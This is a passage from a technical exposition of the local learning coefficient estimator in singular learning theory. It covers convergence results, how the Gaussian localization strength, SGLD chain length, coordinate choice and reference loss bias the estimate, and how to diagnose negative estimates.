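**λ̂(w\*) = nβ [E L_n(w) − L_n(w\*)], with β = 1/log n,**

where E is the average under the localized tempered posterior. The definition takes w* to be a local minimum of the population loss. In practice people use a parameter found by training, which raises separate questions about the reference loss.

Apart from the factor nβ, the formula resembles older flatness measures from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the error of randomized predictors. Those measures usually perturb the weights with a fixed Gaussian of variance σ². The average rise in loss is then about σ²/2 times the sum of the curvatures, so sharper directions contribute more. In λ̂, the perturbations depend partly on the loss, and sharper directions get smaller ones. Every quadratic direction then contributes about 1/2, as long as the localizing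 Gaussian term is weak compared with the loss term in that direction.

Lau and colleagues, who published the estimator at the AISTATS conference in 2025, fixed β at 1/log n. Later work often treats β as a setting to choose. For example, *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) lists n, β and γ as hyperparameters.

### Convergence with a sharp cutoff

The theorem of Elliott and colleagues about which temperatures recover λ applies to a posterior with a hard boundary. Let U be a sufficiently small neighbourhood of w*, and let E_U be the average under the tempered posterior restricted to U. With L_n written in place of their regret, the theorem is that

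nβ (E_U[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*)) → λ(U)

in probability. Besides the limits on β and nβ, the main conditions are:

- The parameter space is compact, and the prior is analytic and positive everywhere.
- The loss on a single sample is analytic in the parameters and has a finite moment of some even order above two.
- Near the best parameters, no single outcome contributes a negative loss.
- At w*, the variance is relatively finite. This means that when w moves away from w*, the mean squared change in the loss on one sample is at most a constant times the excess loss.

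Log-likelihood ratios do not meet the third condition. For supervised learning with a realizable distribution, Elliott and colleagues therefore take the missing step from Watanabe's earlier theory. They say the proof still works but do not write out every change it needs.

A more direct way to get the result for likelihoods is to treat the ball as the entire parameter space of a smaller model, with the prior rescaled to integrate to 1 on it. Lau and colleagues do this for the free energy, and *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes that the LLC is the ordinary learning coefficient of this smaller model. Watanabe's WBIC theorem then applies to the smaller model if it meets the theorem's conditions and β is a fixed multiple of 1/log n.

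Realizability does not guarantee those conditions at every local minimum. If w* has a higher loss than the best parameters elsewhere, no parameter in the ball reproduces the true distribution, even if one outside it does. Elliott and colleagues say that relatively finite variance has to be verified separately at such a point. The condition is needed only to control noise, and the corresponding result for the population loss holds at every local minimum without it.

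They also prove convergence when the mean of T independent draws from the restricted posterior replaces the exact average. That result takes T to infinity first and n second, so it does not give the number of draws needed at a particular n. The gamma distribution from the previous section gives a rough answer. If m = 1, a single draw of nβ times the excess loss has variance λ, so the standard error of the mean is about √(λ/T). With λ = 100, a thousand independent draws would give a standard error of 0.32. Successive samples from a practical sampler are not independent, so more are needed to reach the same standard error.

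### When a nearby minimizer is more degenerate

The theorem's limit is λ(U), the smallest coefficient of any equally good parameter in U. It equals λ(w*) only if w* is at least as degenerate as the others. Lau and colleagues assume this condition holds.

The assumption restricts only the size of the neighbourhood. If more degenerate minimizers existed arbitrarily close to w*, every ball around w* would have the lower exponent, and so would w* itself. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) proves more generally that the LLC is lower semicontinuous on the set of minimizers. This means the LLC can drop suddenly at a special point but cannot be lower at points arbitrarily close to it. Near w* the LLC takes only finitely many values, so a small enough ball always satisfies the assumption.

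The loss w1²w2⁴ shows what happens when the ball is too large. At w* = (0, 1) the loss is quadratic in w1 and flat in w2, so the LLC is 1/2. Along the line w2 = 0, the LLC is 1/4. A ball of radius 0.5 around w* doesn't reach that line, so the estimator converges to 1/2. A ball of radius 1.5 includes part of the line, so the estimator converges to 1/4, which is the LLC at points on the line rather than at w*.

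Ordinary trained parameters may well be in this position. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) distinguishes specially constructed minimizers of deep linear networks, where the local coefficient equals the global one, from generic minimizers, where the two may differ.

### The conjecture about the Gaussian

No comparable theorem covers the version that people use. Lau and colleagues state that the free energy with the Gaussian and the local WBIC both begin with

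nL_n(w*) + λ̃(w*) log n,

for some common coefficient λ̃(w*). They describe the proof as a direct extension of Watanabe's. This justifies using one in place of the other, but does not show that λ̃(w*) is the LLC. They conjecture that it is, "given certain conditions on γ", and leave both the conditions and the proof to future work. Their experiments agreed with the conjecture, and no proof seems to have appeared since.

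The conjecture cannot hold for every w* if γ stays fixed as n grows. A fixed Gaussian is a positive prior on the whole parameter space, and such a prior does not affect the learning coefficient. Elliott and colleagues also observe that the limit is independent of the Gaussian's width. The limit is the global coefficient if w* is a global minimum. Otherwise, the posterior eventually moves to parameters with a lower loss, and the estimate falls without bound.

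At realistic values of n, the fixed-γ limit may be irrelevant. In the earlier example w1²w2⁴, with the Gaussian centred on (0, 1), no noise, and nβ = 4,600 (about 50,000 data points), the exact average is 0.24 for γ = 1, close to the global coefficient of 1/4, and 0.49 for γ = 100, close to the local coefficient of 1/2. The second figure would also fall to 1/4 as n grew, but nβ would have to reach about 10^84 before half of the posterior was near the line w2 = 0.

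The same example suggests possible conditions on γ. The probability near the line w2 = 0, relative to the probability near w*, is roughly e^(−γ/2) (nβ)^(1/4). To keep this ratio small, γ must be well above ½ log(nβ), which is 4.2 here. But γ must also be much smaller than the loss's restoring force, which grows with nβ, or the Gaussian will shrink the estimate. At (0, 1), this means γ must be far below 9,200. For a loss of w⁴ with its minimum at w*, the upper limit would be about √(nβ), or 68.

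So a general result would probably need γ to grow faster than log(nβ) but slower than some power of nβ that depends on the singularity. This reasoning leaves out the noise in L_n and is not a proof. A user also can't use it to choose γ, because both limits depend on geometry that is unknown for a trained network.

| Version of the posterior | Limit as n grows | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sharp cutoff at a small neighbourhood U | λ(U), which equals λ(w*) if U is small enough | Proved, under the conditions above |
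| Gaussian with fixed γ, w* a global minimum | The global coefficient | Follows from the theory for the whole parameter space |
| Gaussian with suitable γ | λ(w*) | Conjectured |

### The algorithm

The inputs are w*, the data, γ, a step size η, a batch size and a number of steps. The algorithm of Lau and colleagues is then:

1. Set β = 1/log n and start at w = w*.
2. Draw a minibatch and record its average loss at w.
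3. Let g be the gradient of that minibatch loss. Move w by (η/2)[γ(w* − w) − nβg], then add independent Gaussian noise of variance η to every coordinate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. Discard the early part of the run and average the remaining recorded losses.
5. Subtract L_n(w*), computed on all the data, and multiply by nβ.

Steps 2 and 3 are stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). With full gradients and infinitely small steps, the process would be a Langevin diffusion, whose long-run distribution is the localized posterior. SGLD approximates it with finite steps and minibatch gradients, so each step takes about as much computation as a step of ordinary training. Nobody has quantified the errors this approximation introduces for neural networks. Elliott and colleagues note that a constant step size leads to the wrong long-run distribution even for strongly convex losses, and that the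 known convergence results for shrinking steps rely on assumptions that usually fail for neural networks. The estimator can also use other samplers. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* uses a variant of SGLD that adapts the step size to each parameter, and the study of physics-informed networks uses the No-U-Turn sampler, which sets its path lengths automatically.

Reusing the minibatch loss in step 2 avoids a pass over the full data for every sample. If the minibatch is newly drawn, its loss is an unbiased estimate of L_n(w), so the errors tend to average out. In the variance estimator from the previous section, they would inflate the result, because noise adds to a variance. Cai measured this effect in small networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. At one checkpoint, the estimated minibatch noise accounted for 77.5% of the uncorrected variance.

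### Three separate errors

Let λ_γ be the value that the formula would give at the actual n with an exact average under the Gaussian-localized posterior. Let λ_U be the corresponding value with a sharp cutoff at a suitably small U. Then

λ̂ − λ(w*) = (λ̂ − λ_γ) + (λ_γ − λ_U) + (λ_U − λ(w*)).

The three brackets are the errors from sampling, localization and finite n. Cai similarly distinguishes between what a finite run measures, what an exact average at a given scale would measure, and the limiting coefficient.

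Better sampling affects only the first bracket. If several long runs agree, that is some evidence that λ̂ is close to λ_γ, but λ_γ may still be far from the LLC. In the example with γ = 1, a perfect sampler would return 0.24 at a point whose LLC is 0.5.

The localization error depends on γ and can have either sign. A Gaussian that is too wide lets the samples reach other minimizers, while one that is too narrow keeps them so close to w* that the loss barely rises.

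The error from finite n remains even with a perfect sampler and a sharp cutoff, and it is the only error the convergence theorem addresses. It includes the random shift and the multiplicity correction from the previous section, and both shrink very slowly as n grows.

These errors can also cancel. In the earlier example with a lower minimum at a distance of 5, the exact average under the Gaussian is about 46 too low. But a chain that starts at w* may never cross the region of high loss between the two minima. It then fails to sample the intended distribution and gives a better estimate of the LLC as a result. Running the chain for much longer could make the estimate worse.

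## What the Gaussian term does to the estimate

For simple losses, one can calculate λ_γ, the value the estimator would give with exact sampling, and see which parts of the geometry the Gaussian hides.

The calculations below assume an exact sampler and no noise in the training loss. The parameter w* is at the origin, K is the excess loss and t stands for nβ. Unless stated otherwise, n is one million and β = 1/log n, so t is about 72,400. The posterior is then proportional to

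exp(−tK(w) − γ|w|²/2),

and λ_γ is the average of tK(w).

### A quadratic loss loses its flat directions

Let K(w) = ½ Σ h_i w_i², with every curvature h_i positive. The exponent is a sum of squares, so the posterior is itself a Gaussian, with precision th_i + γ in direction i. The average of w_i² is 1/(th_i + γ), and therefore

λ_γ = ½ Σ th_i / (th_i + γ).

Each direction should contribute ½ to the estimate, but it does so only if its curvature is well above γ/t. A direction with curvature exactly γ/t contributes ¼, and one ten times flatter contributes about 0.05. With γ = 1, γ/t is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, and with 50,000 data points it would be 2.2 × 10⁻⁴.

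Apart from the factor ½ and the use of nβ in place of n, this is the sum that David MacKay called the effective number of parameters in his work on Bayesian neural networks in the early 1990s. It counts the directions in which the data constrain the weights more tightly than the prior does.

Suppose a network has 100 directions with curvature 1, 1,000 with curvature 10⁻³ and 10,000 with curvature 10⁻⁶. Its LLC is half the number of directions, or 5,550.

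| γ | From h = 1 | From h = 10⁻³ | From h = 10⁻⁶ | λ_γ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50 | 493 | 338 | 881 |
| 10 | 50 | 439 | 36 | 525 |
| 100 | 50 | 210 | 4 | 263 |
| 1,000 | 49 | 34 | 0 | 83 |

When a run goes wrong, Lau and colleagues recommend keeping γ between 1 and 10. In this example, λ_γ falls by 40% across that range and is far below the LLC at both ends. If the curvatures were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, every tenfold increase in γ would lower λ_γ by about the same amount, so no range of γ would give a stable estimate.

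When γ is much larger than every th_i, the formula becomes (t/2γ) Σ h_i. This is nβ times the older PAC-Bayes flatness measure for a Gaussian of variance 1/γ. Doubling every curvature then doubles the estimate, although the LLC stays the same.

### Degenerate directions tolerate less

Now take one direction in which the loss is w^(2k), so that λ = 1/(2k). Substituting w = s/t^(1/(2k)) turns the exponent into

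−s^(2k) − (γ/t^(1/k)) s²/2.

Only the ratio γ/t^(1/k) matters. The Gaussian is harmless if γ is far below t^(1/k), and that limit drops quickly as k rises. Integrating by parts gives the exact value

λ_γ = (1 − γE[w²]) / (2k),

where E[w²] is the average of w² under the localized posterior. The table gives the results for four powers.

| Loss | λ | t^(1/k) | γ = 1 | γ = 10 | γ = 100 | γ = 1,000 |
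| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| w² | 0.500 | 72,400 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.497 |
| w⁴ | 0.250 | 269 | 0.250 | 0.247 | 0.221 | 0.083 |
| w⁶ | 0.167 | 42 | 0.165 | 0.154 | 0.078 | 0.001 |
| w⁸ | 0.125 | 16 | 0.123 | 0.103 | 0.018 | 0.000 |

The Gaussian's effect depends on how far the samples would spread without it. For w² they typically stay within about 0.003 of the minimum, and for w⁸ they reach about 0.25. A Gaussian with γ = 100 has a standard deviation of 0.1, so it barely changes the spread for w² but substantially reduces it for w⁸.

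So the relative bias is largest where the loss is most degenerate. The true coefficients of w⁴ and w⁸ differ by a factor of two, but at γ = 100 the estimates differ by a factor of 12. A strong Gaussian term can therefore preserve the order of two minima's coefficients while greatly exaggerating their ratio.

Elliott and colleagues use γ = 200 and nβ = 1,000 in their reinforcement-learning experiments. At these settings, a quadratic direction counts fully only if its curvature is well above 0.2. If the regret rose exactly as w⁴ in some direction, the limit on γ would be √1,000, or about 32, and an exact sampler would give that direction a contribution of about 0.05 instead of 0.25. A coefficient in front of w⁴ would multiply nβ and change these figures. Their estimates rise from about 28 to 126 to 329 over three stages of training. Differences that large may well remain despite such a bias,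 but the individual values are harder to interpret as LLCs.

### Crossing valleys converge slowly at any γ

The loss w1²w2², which appeared earlier as a²b², has λ = 1/2 and multiplicity 2. Multiplying both coordinates by √γ turns the exponent into

−(t/γ²) s1²s2² − (s1² + s2²)/2,

so λ_γ depends only on t/γ². Raising γ tenfold has the same effect as dividing nβ by 100.

The integral has a closed form in terms of Bessel functions. When t/γ² is large it simplifies to

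λ_γ ≈ ½ − 1/(log(t/γ²) + 2.20).

The exact values are 0.425 for γ = 1, 0.386 for γ = 10, 0.278 for γ = 100 and 0.049 for γ = 1,000.

Weakening the Gaussian does not help much here, because it affects how far the samples travel along the two valleys, and the estimate depends on that distance only through a logarithm. Lowering γ to 0.01 raises the estimate only to 0.456. With γ = 1, getting within 10% of the true value would take more than a billion data points. Most of this error comes from the multiplicity and would remain with a sharp cutoff. The earlier formula for the same loss on a square with a uniform prior, ½ − 1/(log t + 1.96), gives almost the same result as the Gaussian at γ = 1.

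### A lower minimum elsewhere

In the three cases so far, the Gaussian term harmed the estimate by being too strong. It can also be too weak to keep the samples near w*.

The earlier example of a lower minimum at a distance of 5 gives a general rule. For a distance D and a gap in loss Δ, the competing factors are e^(tΔ) and e^(−γD²/2). If the two minima have similar shapes, most of the posterior moves to the lower one once

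nβΔ > γD²/2.

For D = 10 and γ = 1, the right-hand side is 50, so a gap of Δ = 50/72,400, or about 0.0007, is enough. With γ = 10 the critical gap is 0.007, and with γ = 100 it is 0.07. A distance of 10 is not large for a modern network, since changing every weight by 0.003 in a network with 11 million weights moves it that far.

The critical gap also depends on the shapes of the minima, because the posterior weight of the low-loss region around each one shrinks roughly as t^(−λ). If the lower minimum has an LLC higher by 10, the exponent in its weight falls by a further 10 log t, or 112, and the critical gap at γ = 1 rises to about 0.0022.

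Once the posterior has moved to the other minimum, λ_γ is roughly that minimum's coefficient minus nβΔ. For minima of similar shape, nβΔ is then at least γD²/2, so the estimate drops by 50 or more in this example and can become negative. As n increased, the estimate would stay near the right value and then fall within a narrow range of n.

Elliott and colleagues warn against settings that let the sampler spend much of its time at parameters that perform better than w*, in effect training the model. They associate this problem with a small γ, a large nβ and a small learning rate. They also describe the opposite failure, with a large γ and a small nβ, in which the samples stay so close to w* that noise dominates the rise in regret.

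*Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* seems to show both the loss of flat directions and the escape to lower loss. Its networks approximate the solution of a heat equation, and the loss is the squared error in that equation divided by 2σ², where σ is an assumed noise level. Dividing σ by 10 therefore has the same effect as multiplying nβ by 100. With γ fixed at 1, the estimate was about 9.5 at σ = 1, slightly higher at σ = 0.1, and often negative at σ = 0.01.

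The paper attributes the slight rise to the greater complexity of models that follow the physics more closely. The quadratic formula offers a simpler explanation, since a larger nβ lowers the curvature threshold and more directions then count toward the estimate. At σ = 0.01, any difference in squared error is weighted 10,000 times as heavily as at σ = 1, so a Gaussian with γ = 1 may no longer keep the samples near w*.

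### Letting γ grow with n

With a fixed γ, the Gaussian eventually stops confining the samples as nβ grows, and affects only how quickly the estimate approaches the global coefficient or, if a lower minimum exists, decreases. Elliott and colleagues add that for any given nβ one can make the Gaussian narrow enough to keep all the samples inside a chosen neighbourhood with high probability. This is true but not sufficient, because in the quadratic formula, narrowing the Gaussian at a fixed nβ sends λ_γ to zero. Whether any γ can confine the samples without pushing the estimate towards zero depends on what the competing minimum looks like.

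**If the competing minimum has the same loss** as w* but an LLC lower by δ, its advantage in the posterior is only about t^δ. To cancel it, γ must be well above

2δ log(nβ)/D².

With δ = 10 and D = 10, γ must be above about 2.2, a value that leaves every direction in the table of powers almost unchanged. But if a more degenerate point with δ = 1/4 lies 0.1 away, γ must be above 560, while a w⁴ direction at w* requires it to be far below 269, so no γ works at this n. The lower bound grows logarithmically in nβ and the upper bound grows as a power, so suitable values appear eventually, but the bounds are a factor of ten apart only when nβ is near 10⁸. This is the case in which the conjecture about the Gaussian could hold with a slowly growing γ.

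**If the competing minimum has a lower loss**, γ must be above 2nβΔ/D², so it has to grow in proportion to nβ. Write c for 2Δ/D² and set γ = cnβ. The quadratic formula becomes

λ_γ = ½ Σ h_i / (h_i + c),

which no longer depends on n. With Δ = 0.01 and D = 10, c is 0.0002, and directions much flatter than that never count, however much data there is. Degenerate directions do worse, because γ eventually exceeds t^(1/k) for every k above 1. Their contributions go to zero.

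This may matter less in practice than in the limit. In the same example, one million data points require a γ of only 14.5, at which a w⁴ direction still contributes 0.246. A moderate Gaussian can therefore keep the posterior near a slightly worse minimum without distorting the estimate much, provided the better minimum is far away. But Δ and D are unknown for a trained network, and there may be many competing minima.

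*Almost Bayesian* (2025), a paper on the dynamics of stochastic gradient descent, notes that using a local learning coefficient requires choosing a scale, the radius r of the ball. In the practical estimator, γ partly sets this scale, but it does not correspond to any single radius because the distance the samples cover varies by direction and also depends on nβ. There has been little systematic work on this. Even for the global coefficient, Takio and Suzuki tested their estimator under one prior and left the influence of other priors to future work.

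### Short chains supply most of the locality

With γ = 1, an exact sampler would give every flat coordinate a standard deviation of 1. That is larger than most individual weights in a typical network, so the perturbed network would probably be useless. Yet Lau and colleagues got sensible results with γ = 1 in their main experiments, probably because their chains were much too short to reach the target distribution.

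The effect of chain length is easy to calculate for a quadratic loss. SGLD adds noise of variance η to each coordinate at every step. After T steps from w*, a flat coordinate has variance

(1 − e^(−ηγT))/γ,

which is about ηT as long as ηγT is small. A Gaussian with localization strength 1/(ηT) would produce the same variance. In a direction with curvature h, and with γ negligible, the chain's contribution to the estimate after T steps is

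½ (1 − e^(−ηTnβh)).

This rises from zero to ½ as the curvature passes 1/(ηTnβ), much as the exact formula does when the curvature passes γ/(nβ). So a short chain with a weak Gaussian behaves roughly like an exact sampler with a strong one. The calculation leaves out minibatch noise, which would spread the samples somewhat further.

The table applies it to the settings that Lau and colleagues report, all with γ = 1.

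| Networks | Step size η | Steps T | Spread √(ηT) | Equivalent γ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deep linear, 1,000 to 10,000 parameters | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 0.071 | 200 |
| Deep linear, 100,000 parameters | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 50,000 | 0.071 | 200 |
| Deep linear, 1 million parameters | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 0.050 | 400 |
| Deep linear, 10 to 100 million parameters | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 0.032 | 1,000 |
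| ResNet18, varying the learning rate | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 3,000 | 0.024 | 1,700 |

In every row, the chain's short length localizes the samples at least 200 times as strongly as the Gaussian does. In the ResNet18 runs, the Gaussian would limit the samples' spread only after about 1/(ηγ), or five million, steps, and the chains had 3,000. With 50,000 training images, nβ is about 4,600, so only directions with curvatures above roughly 0.36 count toward the estimate. The Gaussian with γ = 1 would set that threshold at 0.0002.

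Agreement between runs with γ = 1 and γ = 10 is almost no evidence about whether localization matters, because neither value has much effect at these chain lengths. Varying ηT, the product of step size and chain length, would be a more informative test.

Short chains also explain why the samples seldom reach lower minima. If most of ResNet18's 11 million or so weights diffuse freely, the chain ends about 80 away from w*, much further than the D = 10 of the earlier example. But its typical displacement in any one direction chosen in advance is only 0.024. To reach a given minimum, it would have to move in one particular direction, and noise will almost never take it there unless the loss slopes that way.

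When a trajectory moves into a region of lower loss, Lau and colleagues suggest a smaller step size, a shorter chain or a larger γ. They warn that the first two risk exploring too little and that a large γ can overwhelm the signal from the loss. Their main rule for chain length is to lengthen the chain until the recorded loss stops rising. This is a reasonable check on the steeper directions, but it cannot show that the flatter ones have settled, because the recorded loss looks constant when a direction's contribution is still growing very slowly.

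This reasoning doesn't apply to samplers that explore efficiently. The experiments on physics-informed networks above used the No-U-Turn sampler, which moves much further between samples, so the localization had to come from the Gaussian term with γ = 1. The reasoning also doesn't carry over directly to the experiments of Elliott and colleagues, who ran chains of 6,000 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ but adapted the step size to each parameter.

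No theory yet predicts which region a practical chain covers in a real network. *From Global to Local* calls the question of what determines a chain's "effective support" central to explaining why these samplers work. The quadratic calculation is only a partial answer, because real valleys bend and their curvatures change along them.

### The Gaussian depends on the coordinates

Smooth, invertible changes of coordinates leave the LLC unchanged, but not the Gaussian term. If u is a new set of coordinates and J is the matrix of derivatives of u with respect to w at w*, then near w*

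|u − u*|² ≈ |J(w − w*)|².

A Gaussian that is round in u is therefore elongated in w, unless J preserves lengths. Two people who use the same γ but different coordinates for the same network then sample from different distributions.

Many changes to a network's weights leave its function unchanged. *From Global to Local* lists several besides the rescaling of ReLU units, such as inserting any invertible matrix and its inverse between two linear layers. If a rescaling multiplies a unit's incoming weights by s, it divides their curvatures by s², which has the same effect on their part of the estimate as multiplying γ by s².

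A single linear unit with 100 inputs shows how large the effect can be. The unit predicts y = a(b·x), where b holds the 100 incoming weights and a is the outgoing weight. The inputs are independent with variance 1, the noise in y has variance 1, and the true product ab is a vector of length 1. The minima form a curve along which a shrinks as b grows, and the LLC is 50 at every point on it. At each point, 99 directions have curvature a² and one has curvature a² + |b|².

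With γ = 1 and an exact sampler, λ_γ is about 50 at a = 1, 44 at a = 0.01 and 4 at a = 0.001, although the function and its LLC are the same in all three cases. Short chains are more sensitive to a, because SGLD's noise is also isotropic and its equivalent γ is much larger. With the settings for the largest linear networks in the table, the estimate would be 50 at a = 1 but only about 25 at a = 0.1. Samplers that take larger steps for parameters with small gradients should offset some of this drop.

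Rescaling a trained unit by a factor of 100 is artificial, since ordinary training does not usually leave layers so unbalanced. Lau and colleagues report an experiment confirming that the estimate is invariant to rescaling. This result is compatible with the calculation as long as the important curvatures stay well above the threshold. The deep linear benchmark in *From Global to Local* does not test extreme cases, because its random changes of basis are chosen to keep the weights moderate in size and the sampler stable.

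Normalization layers are a more realistic source of trouble. Doubling all the weights that feed into such a layer leaves its output unchanged but cuts the curvatures for those weights to a quarter, which is equivalent to making γ four times as large. These weights can grow or shrink during training without changing what the network computes, so an estimate made with a fixed γ, step size and chain length could change while the LLC stayed the same.

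## Choosing the reference loss

The estimator multiplies any error in the reference loss by nβ. With a million data points and β = 1/log n, nβ is about 72,400, so a reference loss that is too high by 0.001 lowers the estimate by 72. Watanabe's theorem uses L_n(w0) as the reference, but w0 is unknown for a real network, so people use L_n(ŵ), the loss at the trained parameter, instead.

The reference loss must be computed on the same data as the sampled losses, whichever parameter supplies it. In Takio and Suzuki's Poisson test, WBIC had a variance of 313 across data sets of 750 points, and the reference they subtracted from it had a variance of 314. The difference had a variance of only 0.27, because a data set with many unlikely points raises both. If they had subtracted a fixed population value instead, the estimate would have had a standard deviation of about 2.7, compared with a true coefficient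 of 0.75.

### Using the data twice

Training chooses ŵ to make L_n small, and the estimator then uses L_n(ŵ) as its baseline. Lau and colleagues acknowledge a drawback to using the data twice in this way. They saw no harm from it in deep linear networks, but the labels in that test contained no noise for ŵ to fit.

In a regular model, using the data twice actually helps. Suppose that ŵ minimizes L_n exactly. L_n is then approximately quadratic around ŵ, and without a localizing Gaussian the earlier formula for a quadratic loss gives

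nβ(E_β[L_n(w)] − L_n(ŵ)) = d/2.

This is the right answer at any temperature for which the quadratic approximation holds.

To see what w0 would give, let D_n = n[L_n(w0) − L_n(ŵ)], which measures how much better ŵ fits the training data than w0 does. If the data distribution is realizable, 2D_n approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, so D_n averages d/2. The estimate centred on w0 therefore averages

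d/2 − β·d/2 = (d/2)(1 − 1/log n).

This extends the earlier result for a normal distribution with unknown mean to d parameters. At n = 1,000,000 the estimate is about 7% too low. L_n(ŵ) is the better baseline because the samples fit the same noise as ŵ.

### Why singular models differ

Watanabe warns against replacing w0 by ŵ in singular models, where D_n can be much larger than d/2. The reason is visible in the resolved coordinates used earlier. With v = √n u^k, the excess training loss relative to w0 is

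nK_n = v² − vξ_n,

where ξ_n is the noise. The minimum over v is −ξ_n²/4. But ŵ can also sit anywhere along the set of best parameters, so it ends up where the noise is most favourable. D_n is then about a quarter of the largest value of ξ_n² on that set, counting only places where v can take the same sign as ξ_n. In a realizable model ξ_n² averages 2 at any one point, but its maximum over many points can be far higher.

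For example, suppose a model predicts y as a·f_b(x) plus noise of variance 1, where the feature f_b has variance 1 for every b. If y is pure noise, the excess loss is a²/2, so λ = 1/2 although d = 2. Suppose also that b ranges widely enough that the features behave like 1,000 independent ones. Fitting a to one feature lowers nL_n by half the square of a standard normal variable. The largest of 1,000 such reductions averages about 6, compared with d/2 = 1. At n = 1,000,000, the estimate averages 0.46 with L_n(w0) as the reference and 0.89 with L_n(ŵ).

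The second figure is too high because the samples are spread over all the features, while the reference loss comes from the one that happens to fit the data best. A Gaussian that holds b close to its trained value would remove most of this error, since it would keep the samples near that same feature. Watanabe's warning is about averages over the whole parameter space, so it matters less for a tightly localized estimate.

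### When the difference vanishes

For the same samples, the two references give estimates that differ by exactly βD_n, or D_n/log n. Watanabe's theory shows that if the parameter space is compact, D_n stays bounded in probability as n grows, even for singular models. The difference therefore vanishes like 1/log n, and both estimates converge to the same limit. But the convergence can be very slow. In the example with 1,000 features, getting the difference below 0.05 would take about 10^52 data points.

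A bounded D_n means that ŵ fits the training data better than w0 by only about 1/n per example. A network that memorizes noisy labels beats w0 by much more. Suppose label noise keeps the population loss from falling below 0.05, but the network reaches a training loss of zero on 50,000 examples. Then D_n is about 2,500, and D_n/log n is 231. A network of fixed size cannot go on memorizing as n grows, so the theorem would apply eventually, but we can infer little from that about the network at hand. Most of the ResNet18 runs by Lau and colleagues reached a training loss of about zero.

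With cross-entropy, scaling up a classifier's outputs keeps lowering the loss once the classifier labels every training example correctly, so L_n has no minimum at any finite ŵ. This is one reason the assumption of a compact parameter space matters.

L_n(w0) would be a poor reference for a memorizing network even if we knew it. Samples close to ŵ have memorized most of the same labels, so subtracting L_n(w0) = 0.05 instead of L_n(ŵ) = 0 would make the estimate 231 too low. L_n(ŵ) is the workable choice, but the estimate then describes the shape of the training loss around ŵ, which may differ from that of the population loss.

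### Parameters that are not minima

Many published estimates come from checkpoints in the middle of training, where the loss still slopes downhill. Strictly, there is no LLC at such a point, because part of every ball around it has a lower loss than the point itself, so the volume V(ε) does not shrink to zero as ε does. The formula still returns a number, but that number depends on the slope.

Take one direction x in which the loss has slope g and curvature h, so that L_n(w) − L_n(w*) = gx + ½hx². Without a localizing Gaussian, the posterior centres on the true minimum at x = −g/h, where the loss is lower by Δ = g²/(2h). The estimate is

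λ̂ = ½ − nβg²/(2h) = ½ − nβΔ.

It becomes negative once g² exceeds h/(nβ). With h = 1 and a million data points, a slope of 0.004 is enough.

The same subtraction applies in any number of dimensions, as long as the samples settle around the nearby minimum. If the estimate centred on that minimum is 1,000, a checkpoint with a loss 0.005 higher gives 638, and one with a loss 0.02 higher gives −448. The first value looks plausible, so a positive estimate is no evidence that w* is a minimum.

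In flat directions, only the Gaussian stops the descent, and the slope contributes −(nβ)²|g|²/γ to the estimate, where |g| is the length of the gradient in those directions. A short chain stops earlier, and after T steps of size η the contribution is about −(ηT/2)(nβ)²|g|². With the settings that Lau and colleagues used for ResNet18 when varying the learning rate, this is −6,400|g|², or −64 for a gradient of length 0.1. Gradients often shrink during training, which would make the estimates rise even if the curvatures stayed the same.

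*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracked estimates through training. It acknowledges that checkpoints are typically not local minima but reports stable estimates when the localization is strong enough. The formula for flat directions may explain this. For its language models, the study set nβ to only about 22 and γ to at least 100, so the slope's contribution to the estimate is less than 10|g|² in size. With a million data points, β = 1/log n and γ = 100, the contribution would be about 50 million times |g|². The drawback of the study's settings is that directions with curvatures much below 2 contribute little to the estimate.

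At a **saddle**, the gradient is zero but the loss curves downward in some directions. For a quadratic loss and negligible γ, a direction with curvature −k contributes ½(1 − e^(ηTnβk)) to the estimate after T steps. At the same ResNet18 settings, this contribution is −0.16 for k = 0.1, −7.5 for k = 1 and −127 for k = 2. Each upward direction contributes up to ½, so the estimate at a saddle can still be positive.

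**Early stopping** leaves a slope on purpose, because training ends when the loss on held-out data stops improving, while L_n could still fall.

Weight decay has a similar effect if the sampler leaves it out. In one set of experiments, Lau and colleagues trained with a penalty α|w|² but estimated the LLC with the unpenalized loss L_n. At a minimum of the penalized loss, the gradient of L_n is −2αw, so L_n still falls as the weights grow. Their estimates were lower with stronger regularization, and this slope could explain part of the drop. How much is unclear, because the argument fails for weights that feed into normalization layers, where rescaling does not change the loss.

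### Reading a negative estimate

Averaging hides the cause of a negative estimate, but the sequence of recorded losses usually reveals it.

| Cause | What the losses do | How to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slope at w* | Fall below the reference early, in every chain | Compute the gradient of L_n at w* |
| Saddle | Stay level or rise, then fall faster and faster | Look for negative curvatures at w* |
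| Lower minimum nearby | Rise and level off, then drop at different times in different chains | Increase γ or shorten the chain |
| Mismatched reference | Differ from the reference on average before the sampler moves | Recompute both on the same data with the same settings |
| Minibatch noise | Scatter around a steady level, with an average whose sign depends on the seed | Average over more batches |

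Dropout can cause a mismatch if it is on during sampling but off when computing the reference loss. Minibatch noise matters most when the LLC is small. If per-example losses have standard deviation σ, then T independent batches of m examples give the LLC estimate a standard error of about nβσ/√(mT). With 50,000 data points, β = 1/log n, σ = 0.5, and 200 batches of 512, that is about 7.

Running the chain again with full gradients and no added noise is a useful check for slopes. Any fall in the loss is then due to the gradient alone, and multiplying that fall by nβ gives the amount by which the gradient lowers the estimate. For a quadratic loss, the effects of the gradient and the noise add exactly.

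*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* recommends plotting the running estimate after each step, next to the traces of the individual chains. Its examples of failed runs include one where the estimate explodes because the gradient term is too large, one where the estimate is still rising when the chain ends, and one where weak localization lets the chain escape to a better optimum. A running average reacts slowly, so a late escape shows up sooner in the raw losses.

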